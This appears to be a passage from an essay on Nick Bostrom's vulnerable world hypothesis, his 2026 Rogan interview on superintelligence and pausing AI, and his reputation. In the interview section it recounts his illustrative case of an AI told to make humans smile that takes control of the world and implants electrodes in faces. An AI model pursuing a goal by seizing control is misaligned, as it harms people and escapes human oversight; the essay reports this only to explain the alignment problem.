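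Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without explaining why, which would have revealed it. If he had convinced President Roosevelt to close every physics department in the country, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. Scientists abroad would have found the method for themselves. Governments might then have tried to confiscate the world's glass and batteries, though probably only after a few cities had been destroyed. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without electricity under constant surveillance, and the authorities execute anyone caught with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more.

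The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, we will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless we leave what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That is his name for the present world order, and he defines it by three features:

1. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
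2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are after money, power or comfort for themselves, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls those few the "apocalyptic residual", and there needn't be many of them. If one person in ten million would blow up a city given the chance, a world of 7.7 billion people contains 770 of them, each able to destroy a city with one bomb. The more destructive a weapon is, the less it matters how easy it is to make. If a small nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions, one success would be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

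Some black balls would be dangerous even without fanatics. If a new technology had made missile submarines easy to track during the Cold War, each superpower might have hoped to destroy the other's arsenal in a first strike, and each would have had to fear that the other was about to try. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, people could have warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees just by going about their ordinary business.

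A technology can also be more dangerous than its inventors think. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Scientists on the wartime bomb project had calculated that a nuclear explosion wouldn't set the atmosphere on fire. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in that one.

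Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true without making proposition 1 true, because proposition 1 requires something that permanently stops nearly every civilization from reaching technological maturity. A civilization might lose 15 percent of its people, recover, and reach maturity some centuries later.

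### What the remedies would cost

In principle, a civilization could protect itself by ending technological development. This would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere, and Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. A civilization could also try to change people's motives, but he sees limited promise in that too, because a program that made half of the 770 would-be bombers harmless would still leave 385. He therefore concentrates on much stronger policing and global governance.

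These two remedies work against different dangers. Policing could stop the person with the battery and the glass, but not two governments that each fear the other's first strike. Restraining them requires an authority or agreement that can bind states. Neither remedy obviously helps with a danger everyone has overlooked, because even well-coordinated governments would go ahead with a technology they wrongly believed to be safe.

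Bostrom concludes that a general defense against inventions like easy nukes would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. In some scenarios, the system would have to be running before anyone made the dangerous discovery, so people would have to give up their privacy while the threat was still hypothetical. A milder idea is to build the system in advance and switch it on only in an emergency. Bostrom discussed the possible need for such "turnkey totalitarianism" with the author Sam Harris on Harris's podcast, according to the episode description copied in the forum post *Nick Bostrom on Sam Harris podcast*.

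A ready-made system of control may be used for a purpose other than the intended one. A government able to stop any small group from building a weapon could also stop any small group from organizing against it, and opponents of a world government would have no other country to flee to. If such a regime could never be removed, it might also count as an existential catastrophe, since the term covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

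Bostrom answers that even people very suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept a lot more of it if it were necessary to prevent the destruction of whole regions. They probably would, but nobody knows whether it is necessary, and surveillance does harm whether or not a technology that destructive is possible. He grants that his argument doesn't settle the matter, because other considerations would also have to be weighed. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

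Less drastic measures could address particular dangers. For example, governments could limit DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies that sell it as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes DNA. This would make it harder to build a pathogen at home without requiring governments to watch the entire population. Bostrom counts it as only partial protection because it would do nothing about inventions nobody has thought of yet.

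### Back on the show in 2026

Bostrom returned to the show for episode 2525, dated 14 July 2026. Rogan opened by describing their earlier conversation as an argument that we are probably living in a simulation, leaving out the other two propositions of Bostrom's argument. They didn't reopen the dispute, and spent the show discussing AI and what people would do in a world without work. The transcript doesn't label the speakers, so some remarks are hard to attribute with certainty, but Bostrom's main positions are identifiable.

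Bostrom said we can't rule out superintelligence within a few years. This is a weaker claim than predicting it, since someone who gives it a one in ten chance can't rule it out either. But if preparing takes years, the possibility is enough to make it urgent to start.

Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of the episode, covers the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems serve human values. Bostrom had emphasized this problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In one of his examples, an AI does harm without hating anyone, because it has a badly chosen goal and enough power to pursue it. People give the AI the goal of making humans smile. While it is weak, it does useful or amusing things. Once it is superintelligent, it finds that it can get more smiles by taking control of the world and putting electrodes into people's facial muscles.

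Bostrom told Rogan that, despite his worries about AI, he doesn't advocate a pause in its development, though he sees value in a short one at the right time. One of his reasons against delay is that roughly 65 million people die every year, and a superintelligence on our side could prevent a great many of those deaths.

This consideration is weaker than it may sound. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and 65 million is about 0.8 percent of them. If a safe superintelligence would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a generous assumption, a year's pause would allow 65 million deaths. But if the pause lowered the chance that superintelligence kills everybody by one percentage point, it would save 82 million lives on average. On these assumptions, a year's pause is worth it if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.8 points. If superintelligence would prevent only half of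 the deaths, the threshold falls to about 0.4 points. Anyone who also counts the people who could live in later centuries should accept a much smaller reduction.

By the same arithmetic, a pause might need to be short and well timed. Each additional year of delay does about as much harm as the one before, while the benefit depends on what researchers can learn in that year. If they can study the most dangerous systems only once those systems nearly exist, a year's pause at that stage could do far more good than one long before it.

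Developers would also have to keep to a pause, and Shortform mentions competitive pressure among the topics of the conversation. In a similar case in his 2019 paper, Bostrom imagines that the leaders of the wartime bomb project had found a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would burn off the atmosphere, and needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They would have wanted everybody to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler wouldn't wait. An AI developer who expects a less careful rival to carry on has a similar reason not to stop, even if every developer would prefer that all of them stopped.

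In the 2026 conversation, Bostrom still counted synthetic biology and nuclear war among the risks to humanity. This makes the case for delay harder to judge, because a world that waits for superintelligence stays exposed to these other dangers. If a well-behaved superintelligence would help us deal with them, that exposure is another disadvantage of waiting. But if AI makes it easier to design pathogens, rushing would increase the danger from synthetic biology.

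The show's discussion of life after work was close to the subject of *Deep Utopia*, the book Bostrom published in March 2024. In it, he supposes that superintelligence arrives and things go well, and asks how good life would then be. Machines would do every job better than people, and he thinks the loss of purpose would spread beyond jobs to many leisure activities. A person who gardens partly for the vegetables, or runs to stay healthy, would no longer need to do either.

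### What happened to Bostrom's reputation

Nobody seems to have measured how the 2019 episode affected public opinion of Bostrom. That would take something like surveys before and after the broadcast, or at least search and book sales figures from the weeks around it. The indirect evidence shows that people remembered the episode, but not whether they thought better of him because of it.

Bostrom was well known before the show. Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, among others, had praised *Superintelligence*. The simulation argument had inspired a 2012 play in New York and had its own scene in a 2018 episode of the television series *Atlanta*. Bostrom mentions both on his web page about the argument. He also had prominent critics. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a long 2015 profile in The New Yorker, reported that many leading AI researchers considered his basic views implausible or a distraction.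 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex".

Bostrom doesn't seem to regard the Rogan episode as an embarrassment. He lists it first among the videos on the same page, ahead of the discussions with Lex Fridman and the physicist Sean Carroll, and in his FAQ he jokes about Joe's notorious "fourth option". Fridman raised the exchange six months later. This suggests that the dispute became part of how people in this small world of long interviews thought of Bostrom. It is little evidence of what the millions who may have heard it once thought, and the few recorded reactions from ordinary listeners are mixed.

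Rogan's own summary in 2026 may be the best evidence of what people remembered from the interview. A host's opening remark is bound to simplify, but if Rogan remembered only the third proposition almost seven years later, many of his listeners probably did too. The show may therefore have made Bostrom better known for a conclusion he doesn't draw.

Later events probably affected his standing more than the show did. In January 2023 he apologized for an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, as a postgraduate student. In it he claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He called the slur repulsive and said he completely repudiated the email. Many critics weren't satisfied. Andrew Anthony wrote in The Guardian that Bostrom had conspicuously failed to withdraw the central claim about race and intelligence. Oxford condemned the language and opened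 an investigation. That August it concluded that his apology was sincere and said it did not consider him a racist.

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, according to the biographical note to the Clearer Thinking podcast's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024). The closure came 15 months after the apology, but the order of events doesn't show that one caused the other. Bostrom had directed the Oxford institute for almost 19 years and now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded. He kept getting invitations, including the one from Clearer Thinking, where he discussed *Deep Utopia* in August 2024.

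Rogan invited Bostrom back in 2026, which shows that the first conversation hadn't put him off. But whatever he thought of it, the increased interest in AI gave him an obvious reason to invite Bostrom again. In The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom, a leading researcher said he worried about AI no more than about overpopulation on Mars, and the article noted that AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door. Eleven years later, Bostrom and Rogan could spend a whole episode on superintelligence without first explaining why anyone should take it seriously.
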